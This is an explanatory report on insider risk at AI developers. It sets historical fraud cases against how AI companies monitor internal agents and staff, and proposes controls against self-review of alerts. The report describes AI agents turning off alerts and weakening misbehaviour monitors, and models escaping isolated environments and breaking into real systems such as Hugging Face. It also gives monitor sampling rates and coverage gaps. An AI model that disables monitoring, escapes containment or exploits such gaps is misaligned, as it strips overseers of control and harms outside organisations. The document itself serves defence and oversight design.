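The inquiry by Britain's Board of Banking Supervision, published in July 1995, found that Barings' own auditors had warned in 1994 that Leeson could override the bank's controls because he ran both trading and settlement. They recommended separating the two roles, but Barings had still not done so when it collapsed in February 1995. At the start of that year, outside auditors had asked about a missing sum of about £50 million, and they accepted documents Leeson had forged to show that an American broker owed the money. Meanwhile, head office kept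 sending him hundreds of millions of pounds for trades that he described as almost free of risk.

He was exposed when his losses grew too large to finance. He left Singapore on 23 February 1995, and colleagues who went through the accounts found losses of more than £800 million, which bankrupted the bank. He later pleaded guilty to deceiving the auditors and cheating the Singapore exchange, and a court there sentenced him to six and a half years in prison.

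Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, did not control settlement, but he had worked in the department that processes and checks trades and knew how its checks worked. From 2005 he made bets far beyond his authority and entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel them out. Investigators for the bank reported in 2008 that its controls had raised about 75 alerts about his trading between June 2006 and January 2008.

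Control staff responded to most of these alerts. When they asked Kerviel about a trade, he said he had made a data-entry mistake or that the paperwork was on its way. He then removed the discrepancy by cancelling the trade, sometimes replacing it with another fictitious one. He backed up some of his answers with forged emails. The investigators found that staff had generally followed their procedures but had not checked whether his explanations were true, even when they were implausible. When the derivatives exchange Eurex asked about his trading in November 2007, the bank's compliance department relied on his explanations in its reply.

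In January 2008 controllers questioned some trades that implied an improbably large exposure to one small broker. Kerviel named a different bank as the counterparty, and this time someone checked with that bank, which knew nothing about the trades. Unwinding his positions cost Société Générale €4.9 billion. Kerviel maintained that his managers knew about his bets and tolerated them as long as the bets made money. French courts convicted him in 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data, and upheld the conviction on appeal. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because Société Générale's own failings had contributed to the loss.

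### A security chief who concealed a breach

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer, so he had much more authority over the response to an alert than Sharp or Kerviel. In November 2016, two hackers told Uber that they had taken data on what turned out to be 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, and Sullivan had given it sworn testimony ten days before. The new breach therefore threatened both the company and the credibility of his testimony.

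His team paid the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws. It also had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had not taken any data. Nobody told the FTC. Uber's alert system had brought the news to its most senior security official within a day, before the concealment began.

Uber hired a new chief executive in August 2017. When he asked about the incident, Sullivan edited his staff's summary to remove the fact that the hackers had obtained personal data. An internal investigation soon uncovered the truth, and that November, a year after the hackers' message, Uber fired Sullivan and announced the breach. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony, and he was later sentenced to three years' probation.

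Sullivan argued on appeal, among other things, that the agreement had retrospectively authorised the hackers' access, so he had no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this and upheld both convictions in March 2025. His defenders have a fair point that others shared responsibility. Former chief executive Travis Kalanick knew about the payment and a company lawyer had helped with the agreements, but prosecutors charged neither of them. Investigators looking only for a rogue security chief would have missed the others who knew.

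### The cases compared

| Case | Role | Conflict of interest | Missed signal | What finally exposed it | Standing of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian Keyu, ByteDance | Research intern | Allegedly helped colleagues look for faults he had caused | Repeated training failures, allegedly from March 2024 | Allegedly caught in the act, July 2024 | Court found breach of contract; appeal pending; account of meetings unproven |
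| Grok prompt changes, xAI | Unnamed employees | Company investigated an instruction that protected its owner | February's change came three months before May's | Users noticed Grok's instructions and answers | Company statements only |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Software engineer | Explained his own uploads to an investigator | Uploads over about a year | Google noticed uploads, then learned of his investor pitch | Jury verdict; details from the indictment |
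| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineer | None known in the inquiry | Possibly his searches about executives | Staff found the recorder | Charge; he pleads not guilty |
| Robert Hanssen, FBI | Counter-intelligence agent | Studied claims of a Soviet spy in the FBI | Brother-in-law's warning; computer break-in | Material bought from a former Russian officer | Guilty plea; official review |
| Nick Leeson, Barings | Trader and manager | Ran trading and settlement | Auditors' warning in 1994 | Losses he could no longer finance | Guilty plea; official inquiry |
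| Jérôme Kerviel, Société Générale | Trader | Supplied the explanations that closed his alerts | About 75 alerts | Supposed counterparty denied the trades | Conviction upheld; bank's own investigation |
| Nickolas Sharp, Ubiquiti | Senior developer | Worked on the response to his own theft | Shortened log retention | Home internet failure revealed his address | Guilty plea |
| Joe Sullivan, Uber | Chief security officer | Handled a breach that undermined his testimony | Payment to hackers labelled as a bug bounty | New management investigated | Conviction upheld on appeal |

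In the five cases from outside AI, the decisive evidence came from a source the insider could not control, such as a Russian archive, another bank or a new chief executive. Nobody caught Hanssen or Kerviel by rereading his explanation. This suggests that an AI company should check an engineer's explanation against records that she and her team cannot edit. It does not prove that such checks usually work, because cases where a check catches someone early seldom become famous.

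The time before exposure ranged from about three months for Sharp to more than twenty years for Hanssen, partly because of what each man did. Sharp revealed the theft by demanding a ransom, and Leeson needed new money every week to cover his losses. Hanssen's spying left no gap in the FBI's accounts, and Russia had good reason to keep it secret. An employee who misused an internal AI model would be more like Hanssen. If the employee copied its answers and told nobody, the company would still have the model and might have no reason to look for a loss.

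Most of the missed signals reached someone who should have looked closer but didn't, for reasons that differed from case to case. Kerviel's controllers at Société Générale thought their job was to clear the discrepancy. More alerts would have helped little there, since there were already about 75. Hanssen's superiors at the FBI accepted a plausible excuse from an agent they trusted, and Barings' managers were pleased with the profits that Leeson appeared to make.

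The comparison with AI developers has limits. A bank can confirm a trade with the other party, and its regulators can demand its records, but when an alert concerns an engineer's session with an internal model, there may be no other party to ask. AI companies can, however, keep a complete transcript of that session, while the FBI had no such record of Hanssen's meetings with the KGB. The Ubiquiti case is probably the closest parallel, since an AI company's administrators often have similar power over logs.

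### Why silence is weak evidence

There is no public case of someone on an AI developer's safety team burying an alert about themselves. It may never have happened, but it is equally possible that nobody has found out, or that a company found out and said nothing. Tian was an intern on a commercial technology team, Ding and Alfozan were engineers, and xAI has not said what job the person who changed Grok's prompt in May did. They all had access that could be misused, but none of them is known to have had the power to close an alert about themselves.

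Successful suppression leaves little for the public to see. If an analyst closes an alert about his own account as a false alarm and nothing bad happens, there is no victim or loss to draw attention to it. A colleague who notices may regard it as a minor breach. Companies usually treat such matters as confidential personnel issues, and a wrongly closed alert with no serious harm behind it would probably not count as a critical safety incident that California requires developers to report. By contrast, incidents caused by AI agents became news partly because the agents broke into other organisations, which could report the break-ins themselves.

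Hanssen spied for more than two decades before his arrest, so someone equally careful who started spying at an AI company in 2022 could easily still be undetected. OpenAI was advertising for an insider-risk investigator as recently as early 2024, and routine monitoring of employees' internal AI agents is newer still.

Some evidence points the other way. AI companies are not good at keeping secrets, and former staff have talked to journalists about subjects from code repositories to board meetings. Dismissals can also become public, as happened with the OpenAI researchers in October 2026. If whole teams routinely closed alerts about one another, someone would probably have said so by now. A leak is less likely to expose a lone analyst who hides his own alert, since he may be the only person who knows about it.

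The lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose each case has a 10 per cent chance of becoming public within a few years, independently of the others. If there had been five cases, the probability of hearing about none of them would be 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. With twenty cases, it would be about 12 per cent. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has the data to measure the real figure. A lower figure seems more realistic for an analyst acting alone, and would make the lack of known cases even weaker evidence.

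## What do AI developers monitor inside the company?

Whether anyone could find a buried alert depends on what the company recorded. Anthropic and OpenAI have described in some detail how they monitor the AI agents their staff use, including how much of the activity they check and how quickly a person sees the result. They have published far less about how they monitor the staff themselves. Monitoring agents also captures some staff activity, because the record of an agent's session often includes what an employee asked it to do, but the systems they describe mostly look for misbehaviour by models.

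### Anthropic's checks on internal agents

Anthropic's main system for monitoring internal coding agents works offline, meaning that software reads the records afterward and cannot stop an action in progress. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also listed security monitoring, checks on proposed changes to its code, and informal monitoring by staff during ordinary use.

The August 2026 Risk Report adds sampling rates, which the blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes. The rates depend on the kind of traffic and on whether the monitor, a Claude model, reads only the agent's output or the prompt as well. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through multi-step tasks.

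| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

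A second stage of software filters out false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories (records of an agent's actions on a task) to human reviewers each week. The reviewers are AI control researchers, who study how to keep models safe even if the models cannot be trusted. Software therefore makes most of the triage decisions, and a genuine alert that the second stage filters out may never reach a person.

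These rates suit the danger Anthropic had in mind, since an agent changing important code can do more damage than a chatbot answering a question. They are much less suited to catching a misbehaving employee. In the earlier example, an analyst spent an evening asking a helpful-only model about malicious software and found her own name in the queue the next morning. If she exchanged 200 messages with the model in an ordinary chat, and the monitor sampled 0.02% of messages at random, the chance that it sampled at least one of hers would be about 4%. Unless another system also monitored the chat, there would probably be no alert.

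Anthropic acknowledges that the monitoring does not cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. It describes these weaknesses only in the unredacted version of the report, which keeps the details from outsiders but not from the engineers who built the system.

Until the summer of 2026, the monitoring also largely missed evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In three of the outside tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, nobody detected the earliest incident for about three months. Anthropic began its investigation after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, but Casar's office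 complained in the letter that Anthropic had not explained what period and types of test these covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents.

Anthropic has since added a classifier to its internal evaluations that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

More monitoring does little good if people dismiss what it finds. Anthropic also uses automated monitors to check its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks that reward a model during training, for flaws that would teach it to cheat. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. The company froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of those in use. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags as false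 positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Anthropic doesn't suggest that anyone acted in bad faith. It has not said whether any of the reviewers had worked on the environments they cleared.

### OpenAI's layers of review

OpenAI used to monitor mainly employees' use of frontier models and its frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every model that was using tools. During limited internal use of a long-running model, the company saw failures that it had not anticipated in its tests. It paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use, according to its report *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

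On 29 October 2026 OpenAI described a larger system with four layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers meant to detect worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. It also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the second layer. Activity from frontier models' reinforcement learning runs and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes directly to the second layer.

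The random sample lets OpenAI estimate what the probes miss. If the later layers found ten real problems in the 5% sample, there would probably be about 200 in all the unflagged activity. The estimate would be too low if the later layers missed problems too. According to Tarre, OpenAI said in March 2026, when it had a simpler monitor, that it could not yet confidently measure how much that monitor missed. OpenAI did not publish detection rates for the new system in October.

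In the second layer, a model checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For frontier training and internal Codex use, these checks run at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards running them at least every 30 minutes.

If that reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent looks into it further and can read the monitored agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI has separate investigators for security incidents that may need intervention and for behaviour that merits research. For sensitive work, including internal Codex use, a final layer compares the monitored agent's transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison might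 also help detect a human insider, who could give an agent a false explanation for a file transfer but might have no control over the network log.

High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging, the automatic summoning of staff on duty, is turned on. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the same announcement, reports that only alerts about frontier training page staff at any hour. Alerts about other work page staff only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. The company attributes these limits to false alarms. As a result, staff may not be alerted promptly when software detects something serious in an employee's Codex session.

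Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described a rule that halts a process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But OpenAI was still working on such a safeguard in late October, according to Diario TI.

OpenAI says it now monitors all internal Codex traffic, along with every reinforcement learning run and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In March it said that less than 0.1% of internal coding-agent traffic went unmonitored, as Tarre reported. METR later estimated that the monitoring system was set up to cover only about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The two figures cover different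 traffic and periods, so they do not necessarily contradict each other.

The monitored agents can also weaken the monitoring. In *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, Ghaffary (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents did so during two internal coding tasks. When a monitor flags a model during training, OpenAI leaves the model's reward unchanged because it worries that a penalty might teach the model to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

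### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented test of this kind of detection, and OpenAI initially failed it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during the evaluations in which the incident began.

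Another warning sign came when the agents used one internal software service so heavily that it failed, which prompted a security investigation. Staff locked the service down but did not yet understand the scale of the problem, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI later admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". Its staff had responded to the immediate fault, much as Société Générale's controllers cleared each discrepancy in Kerviel's trades without discovering its cause.

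OpenAI has since tested its new monitors by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have given staff time to intervene.

OpenAI ran this test on its own system, using an incident whose outcome it already knew, and nobody has published an independent validation. It also uses recorded incidents to assess its monitors, so it may have adjusted them to recognise this one. The replay doesn't show that a person would have acted on the alert. The incident began in evaluations, and alerts from evaluations page staff only during working hours. If the agents had escaped on a Friday evening and the system hadn't paused the work automatically, the escape might have gone unanswered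 for more than 60 hours, until staff returned on Monday.

Better evidence comes from an incident in September, when a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment during a live training run. OpenAI says its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened its containment. Staff can be called in at any hour only for alerts from frontier training, so the September response is weak evidence of how quickly anyone would examine an employee's Codex session.

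### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers' main safety documents contain less about daily monitoring. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes treating a potentially misaligned model much like an untrusted insider, with access controls, logging, auditing and detection of unusual behaviour. The paper is a research plan, so it does not show how much internal activity the company checks.

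Under Meta's February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, only a small number of experts would have access to a model that reached the highest risk level. In its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework*, xAI aimed to prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Neither document gives sampling rates for internal use or the number of alerts that people read. The round-the-clock monitoring that xAI promised after the Grok incidents applied to the chatbot's public answers.

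### What developers record about their staff

The public evidence about how AI developers monitor their own people is fragmentary. OpenAI's advertisement for an insider-risk investigator mentioned combining data from several sources but did not list them. Prosecutors have described questions that Abdulrahman Alfozan asked an internal tool, which suggests that OpenAI keeps at least some records of what employees ask. It is unclear from those descriptions whether anyone reviews the records before a person comes under suspicion. Secrecy keeps such details from thieves, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the monitoring is adequate or fair.

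In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, Anthropic says it aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. AI systems would search these records for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". Anthropic calls this moving towards "eyes on everything" and hopes it will help prevent theft, sabotage and secret manipulation of its models.

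Central records could help investigators compare activity that no single team can currently see in full. In the example of the copied weights, an investigator might find the exception to the detection rule, the file transfer and the closed alert in one place, and notice that the same analyst was responsible for two of them. However, the people who administer such a system would have unusual power to watch their colleagues or remove evidence. Anthropic's public description does not explain who may search the records, who checks those searches, or whether employees would ever learn that they had been the subject of a search.

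Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Employees, including any malicious ones, can therefore learn more than the public about how they are monitored. The plan is still only a goal, and Anthropic has moved other deadlines in the roadmap. It has already reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

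### Which insiders did Anthropic's security standard cover?

Anthropic's earlier promises about insiders led to a dispute in May 2025, when the company first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to a model. The ASL-3 security standard was meant to make model weights hard to steal. Shortly before applying it, Anthropic changed its policy so that the standard no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", who included employees with access to systems that process the weights.

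Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that this could greatly reduce security. Anthropic had presented the change as minor, but outsiders did not know how many employees had such access, and he thought a high proportion might. He also pointed out that employees can judge a company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the standard excludes them, they lose a simple way to tell whether the company is meeting it.

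There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because some engineers must work closely with the weights, and stopping a skilled one who is determined to steal them is much harder than stopping an outsider. A company that claimed to be secure against such engineers might give false reassurance. Greenblatt's complaint about timing is harder to answer, because Anthropic lowered the requirement just before having to meet it.

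Later in 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, questioned whether Anthropic could meet its commitment to resist corporate espionage while its models ran in data centres belonging to larger technology companies. Anthropic's security standard excluded some insiders, so whether it protected against those companies' staff depended partly on whether Anthropic counted them in that group.

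In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. This clarified what the company was claiming, but left open whether the exclusion was wise. The newer goal of keeping central records is stated without that exclusion, but planning to look for misconduct by every insider is a weaker commitment than claiming to be able to prevent it.

### Eleven months without filters on contractor platforms

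Contractors are also insiders, and Anthropic had a serious gap in its oversight of some of them. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through human feedback platforms, where people converse with models and judge their answers. The gap began when Anthropic released the first models with those safeguards. About 50,000 people had access to its models through these platforms, which carried about 133 million exchanges during the gap.

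The vast majority of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic says many vendors' checks could not have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors", its category for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make chemical or biological weapons.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic did not reach any of the company's review systems. But the raw transcripts survived, and Anthropic later had its Claude Sonnet 5 model search everything people had typed during the affected period.

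The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, which used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

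Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The search supports that view but leaves some doubt. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Most of these were probably legitimate work, but they would have included any transcripts from a malicious member of those teams.

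Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the danger at that time from "very low" to "low". It also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

Anthropic learned of another problem on the same platforms in April 2026, only after an outsider tipped it off. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The access route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic says it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

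### From an accidental gap to a deliberate one

Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic created the eleven-month gap on purpose, but a deliberate gap might last as long. A company that can overlook missing logs for 133 million exchanges could more easily overlook missing logs for one employee's account. An investigator who noticed them might assume they were another accident, because the setting that caused the eleven-month gap had a legitimate use inside the company.

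The reassuring result of Anthropic's search is weaker evidence about deliberate gaps in logging. Most contractors presumably did not know that the company had stopped logging their conversations for review, so they had no special reason to misuse the models during that time, whereas an insider who had turned off the logging would know. Anthropic could also reconstruct events because the raw transcripts survived, but someone hiding misconduct would have a reason to delete them.

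### Alerts about the monitoring staff

The people who read alerts about AI agents also use agents. At Anthropic, a control researcher might find that one of the week's 50 trajectories came from her own experiment. At OpenAI, the training team receives pages about training runs, so an engineer might have to judge an alert about a run he set up. This is practical because he probably knows how to stop the run safely, but it is also a clear self-review threat.

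No developer appears to disclose who receives an alert about a member of its monitoring staff. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public descriptions also don't explain whether that staff member can still open the case, change its severity or see who else is looking at it.

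## How can alerts be reviewed so that nobody judges their own?

A company can decide in advance who may close which alerts, and set up its software so that nobody else can. Organisations outside AI have long used most of the rules this would need. Many of these rules appear in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from NIST, the American government's standards agency. NIST last updated it in August 2025 and listed no changes to the controls on separation of duties or the protection of logs.

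The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), a handbook from the CERT researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends 22 practices, including separating duties, monitoring privileged users and controlling changes to systems. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, is about AI developers but covers only the theft or copying of weights. Neither is mainly about analysts who find alerts about themselves in the queue, so a company has to adapt the general advice to that problem.

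### Dividing the work

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve or conceal it. A company first lists the jobs that would be dangerous for one person to hold together. In the example of the copied weights, these are granting exceptions to the storage rules, writing detection rules, triaging alerts and managing the logs. The company gives these jobs to different people and sets their account permissions to match, because a written policy alone would not stop an administrator from using tools meant for another job.

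NIST recommends both steps. For example, it says that staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. It also warns that conflicts can span several systems. An engineer might be able to hide her own copying by approving storage exceptions in one tool and editing the detector's list of exceptions in another, and neither tool alone would show that she could do this.

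Under separation of duties, the analyst who approved an exception cannot also close the alert it triggers. Barings could have used the same rule to stop Leeson from settling his own trades. The rule requires more staff, slows handovers and leaves alerts to reviewers who know less about the systems they judge. NIST claims only that the control reduces abuse "without collusion", so two people who collude can still defeat it.

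Steve Kelly (2025), a retired FBI agent, said in his conference talk *Control & Computer Security* that the team looking for insiders should probably be slightly independent of the security department. He compared it to a company's audit committee, which is separate from management to avoid self-dealing and conflicts of interest. An insider-threat team that reports to the head of security would find it awkward to investigate that person.

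### Automatic recusal

Recusal means removing a reviewer from a case in which he has a personal stake. If reviewers have to recuse themselves, only the honest ones will, so software should check for conflicts before anyone opens the alert. It identifies the person behind the account, looks up her manager and team in the staff directory, and finds who approved any exception or permission involved in the event. Any analyst among these people cannot open the alert, change its severity or see who is handling it. The software then gives the case to the next eligible reviewer on a rota, so a manager cannot choose a friendly one.

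Small details can undermine a rule against reviewing one's own alerts. If an analyst searches for her own account and sees "restricted", she learns that there is a case about her, so the system should respond as if there were none. Each AI agent's account needs a link to the employee who started the agent. Otherwise, an engineer whose agent copied the model weights might be eligible to review the alert. The staff directory will not show friendships, couples or former managers, so staff have to declare those ties themselves.

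Automatic recusal would stop the frightened analyst from closing her own alert or asking a teammate to close it. But a thief inside the company could exploit it by running a job through a strict investigator's account to get that investigator excluded from the case. Someone independent should therefore check any match that removes a key expert.

The rule's main drawback is lost expertise. If it excludes everyone under the same senior manager, it may exclude everyone who understands the system. NIST similarly says that independent assessors of security controls should not assess their own work or have a conflicting interest. But those assessors usually have weeks, while an alert may need an answer in minutes.

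### A second approver

Closing a serious alert should require a second person's approval. Under this two-person rule, the analyst proposes closure and attaches the evidence, but the alert stays open until a second approver, whom software picks at random from the eligible staff, agrees. The approver reads the log and the transcript before the analyst's explanation, so she is less likely to anchor on it. She then approves the closure or sends the case back. The record includes both names.

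A change to a detector needs the same control, because one loosened rule can prevent hundreds of alerts. The person proposing the change gives a reason and an end date. Software runs the new rule on the past month's logs and lists the alerts that would have disappeared. If most of them concern one research group, the second approver can ask why.

NIST calls this dual authorisation and suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. Each organisation chooses which actions need two people, so a company could claim to use dual authorisation and still let a single analyst close any alert.

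Some AI developers have favoured two-person rules for years. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" of every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Under this design, nobody has permanent access to the most critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and receives access for a limited time. Anthropic said it was still putting this into practice.

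Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025. Its later commitments are narrower in some places and broader in others. Its later cuts to standing access imply that some people still have such access, and its plan for central records puts more emphasis on detecting misconduct that access controls fail to prevent.

Approving a colleague's access is also easier than judging her conduct, because the approver usually wants to help and nothing has gone wrong yet. Interviewing Kelly, Buck Shlegeris recalled that Edward Snowden got passwords from colleagues at the National Security Agency by saying he needed them for his job. Kelly replied that sharing a password would no longer be enough, because every secure system now requires further proof of identity. Even with that safeguard, a helpful colleague could still approve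 a request without asking many questions.

Requiring a second approver takes time and exposes sensitive material to another person. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some valuable techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An agent's transcript may contain such a technique, so a company can't recruit approvers from just any department.

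### Logs that another department holds

An administrator who can edit the logs can undo all of these controls. To prevent that, the monitored system immediately sends each new log entry to a separate machine run by another department, such as internal audit. Monitoring staff can read the entries there but cannot change them.

Mathematics can make tampering visible. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the string. In a hash chain, the software calculates the hash of each entry from that entry and the hash before it:

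hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

If somebody alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An administrator who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash from that entry on. The audit department therefore signs the latest hash every few minutes with a secret key and stores the signature elsewhere. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the log still matches the signature.

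NIST lists several ways to protect logs, including signed hashes, storage that nobody can overwrite, a physically separate machine, a different operating system, and a rule that two people must approve any deletion. It explains that people with privileged access who are also under audit may interfere with the records, a risk that applies directly to self-review. If Ubiquiti had kept copies of its logs this way, the evidence would have survived when Sharp shortened the retention period on the original system.

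Hash chains cannot show that an entry is missing if the system never wrote it. NIST advises organisations to raise an alert when logging fails, and in severe cases to shut the system down. Even that might not have exposed the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because the software was working as configured, with logging disabled. Comparing the log with billing records would be more likely to reveal such a gap. If the company billed 10,000 model requests in a day but logged only 7,000, somebody should investigate the other 3,000.

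The log's custodians also gain power, because they hold a detailed record of what their colleagues do. The company can encrypt the log and give the key to a different department, so the custodians can preserve the entries without reading them.

### Random re-review of closed alerts

A second approver sees only serious alerts, so an insider could downgrade an alert to avoid that review. Re-reviewing a random sample of closed alerts gives each one some chance of being checked again. Someone outside the monitoring team draws the sample after the alerts are closed, so analysts cannot predict which cases it will contain. The re-reviewer sees the original evidence but not the first decision, reaches a separate decision, and then compares the two. This has to happen before the underlying logs expire.

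If the company re-reviews a random 5% of closed alerts, each improperly closed alert has a 5% chance of being selected. If an analyst has improperly closed 20 alerts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and it reaches 95% at 59 alerts. Random sampling can therefore catch an analyst who improperly closes many alerts, but it will usually miss an insider who needs to close only one.

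The re-reviewer may also miss a bad closure that has been selected. If they miss one in five, the chance of catching a particular bad closure falls to 4%, and the chance of catching at least one of twenty falls to 56%.

Suppose the company requires a second review of every conflicted alert, meaning one that concerns the reviewer, his manager or his team. A second reviewer with an 80% chance of catching each bad closure would catch sixteen out of twenty on average. The chance that she would miss all twenty is 0.2²⁰, or about one in 95 trillion, but that figure is not believable because it assumes that each miss is independent of the others.

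Collusion violates that assumption. If there is a one in ten chance that the second reviewer has agreed to approve everything the analyst closes, the chance of catching at least one of twenty falls to 90%, and further closures barely improve it. Honest reviewers can also make the same mistake, for example if the whole team believes that overnight transfers from a certain account are always backups. If there is an even chance that the second reviewer shares the mistaken belief behind all twenty closures, she has only a 50% chance of catching any of them.

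| Review of improper closures | Chance of catching one | Chance of catching at least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% random sample, reviewer misses nothing | 5% | 64% |
| 5% random sample, reviewer misses one in five | 4% | 56% |
| Second review of all, misses one in five independently | 80% | Almost 100% |
| The same, with a one in ten chance of collusion | 72% | 90% |
| The same, with an even chance of a shared mistaken belief | 40% | 50% |

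In the last case, an outsider who does not share the belief and reviews a 5% sample would be slightly more likely to catch at least one of the twenty closures than a teammate who reviews every closure. The teammate would still be ten times as likely to catch any given closure. If the company used both reviewers and their errors were independent, the chance of catching at least one would rise to 78%.

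Mandatory review also depends on identifying the conflict of interest. If the software detects only 70% of personal ties, the remaining cases are reviewed only if they fall in the random sample. With the independent error rates, the chance of catching one improper closure would then be about 57% instead of 80%.

The two methods can require similar amounts of work. A team that closes 1,000 alerts a month would re-review 50 of them at random. If 2% of its alerts were conflicted, mandatory review would add another 20. The company could also sample more heavily from alerts with warning signs, such as those an analyst closed without opening the transcript. If it re-reviewed 25% of these, it would have a 99.7% chance of selecting at least one of twenty bad closures.

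All these error rates are illustrative. To replace them with measured ones, a company would have to test its own reviewers.

### Limits on searches about colleagues

Analysts need to search records about employees, but not at will. Before an analyst searches for a colleague by name, the software can require the number of an open case and check that the case is assigned to that analyst. It then logs the exact search. Another team reviews the log for searches with no clear connection to the case. NIST has a control for recording the search terms used in data sets that contain personal information.

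This would deter an analyst from looking up a former partner. It could also expose someone who, like Hanssen, searches for signs that he is under suspicion, but only if somebody reads the search records in time.

Some information needs tighter limits. NIST says organisations can combine logs with personnel records, such as reports of harassment, to look for malicious insiders. It adds that they generally do so only when they already suspect someone, and that they take legal advice first. It also advises them to record whole computer sessions, including keystrokes, only in defined circumstances.

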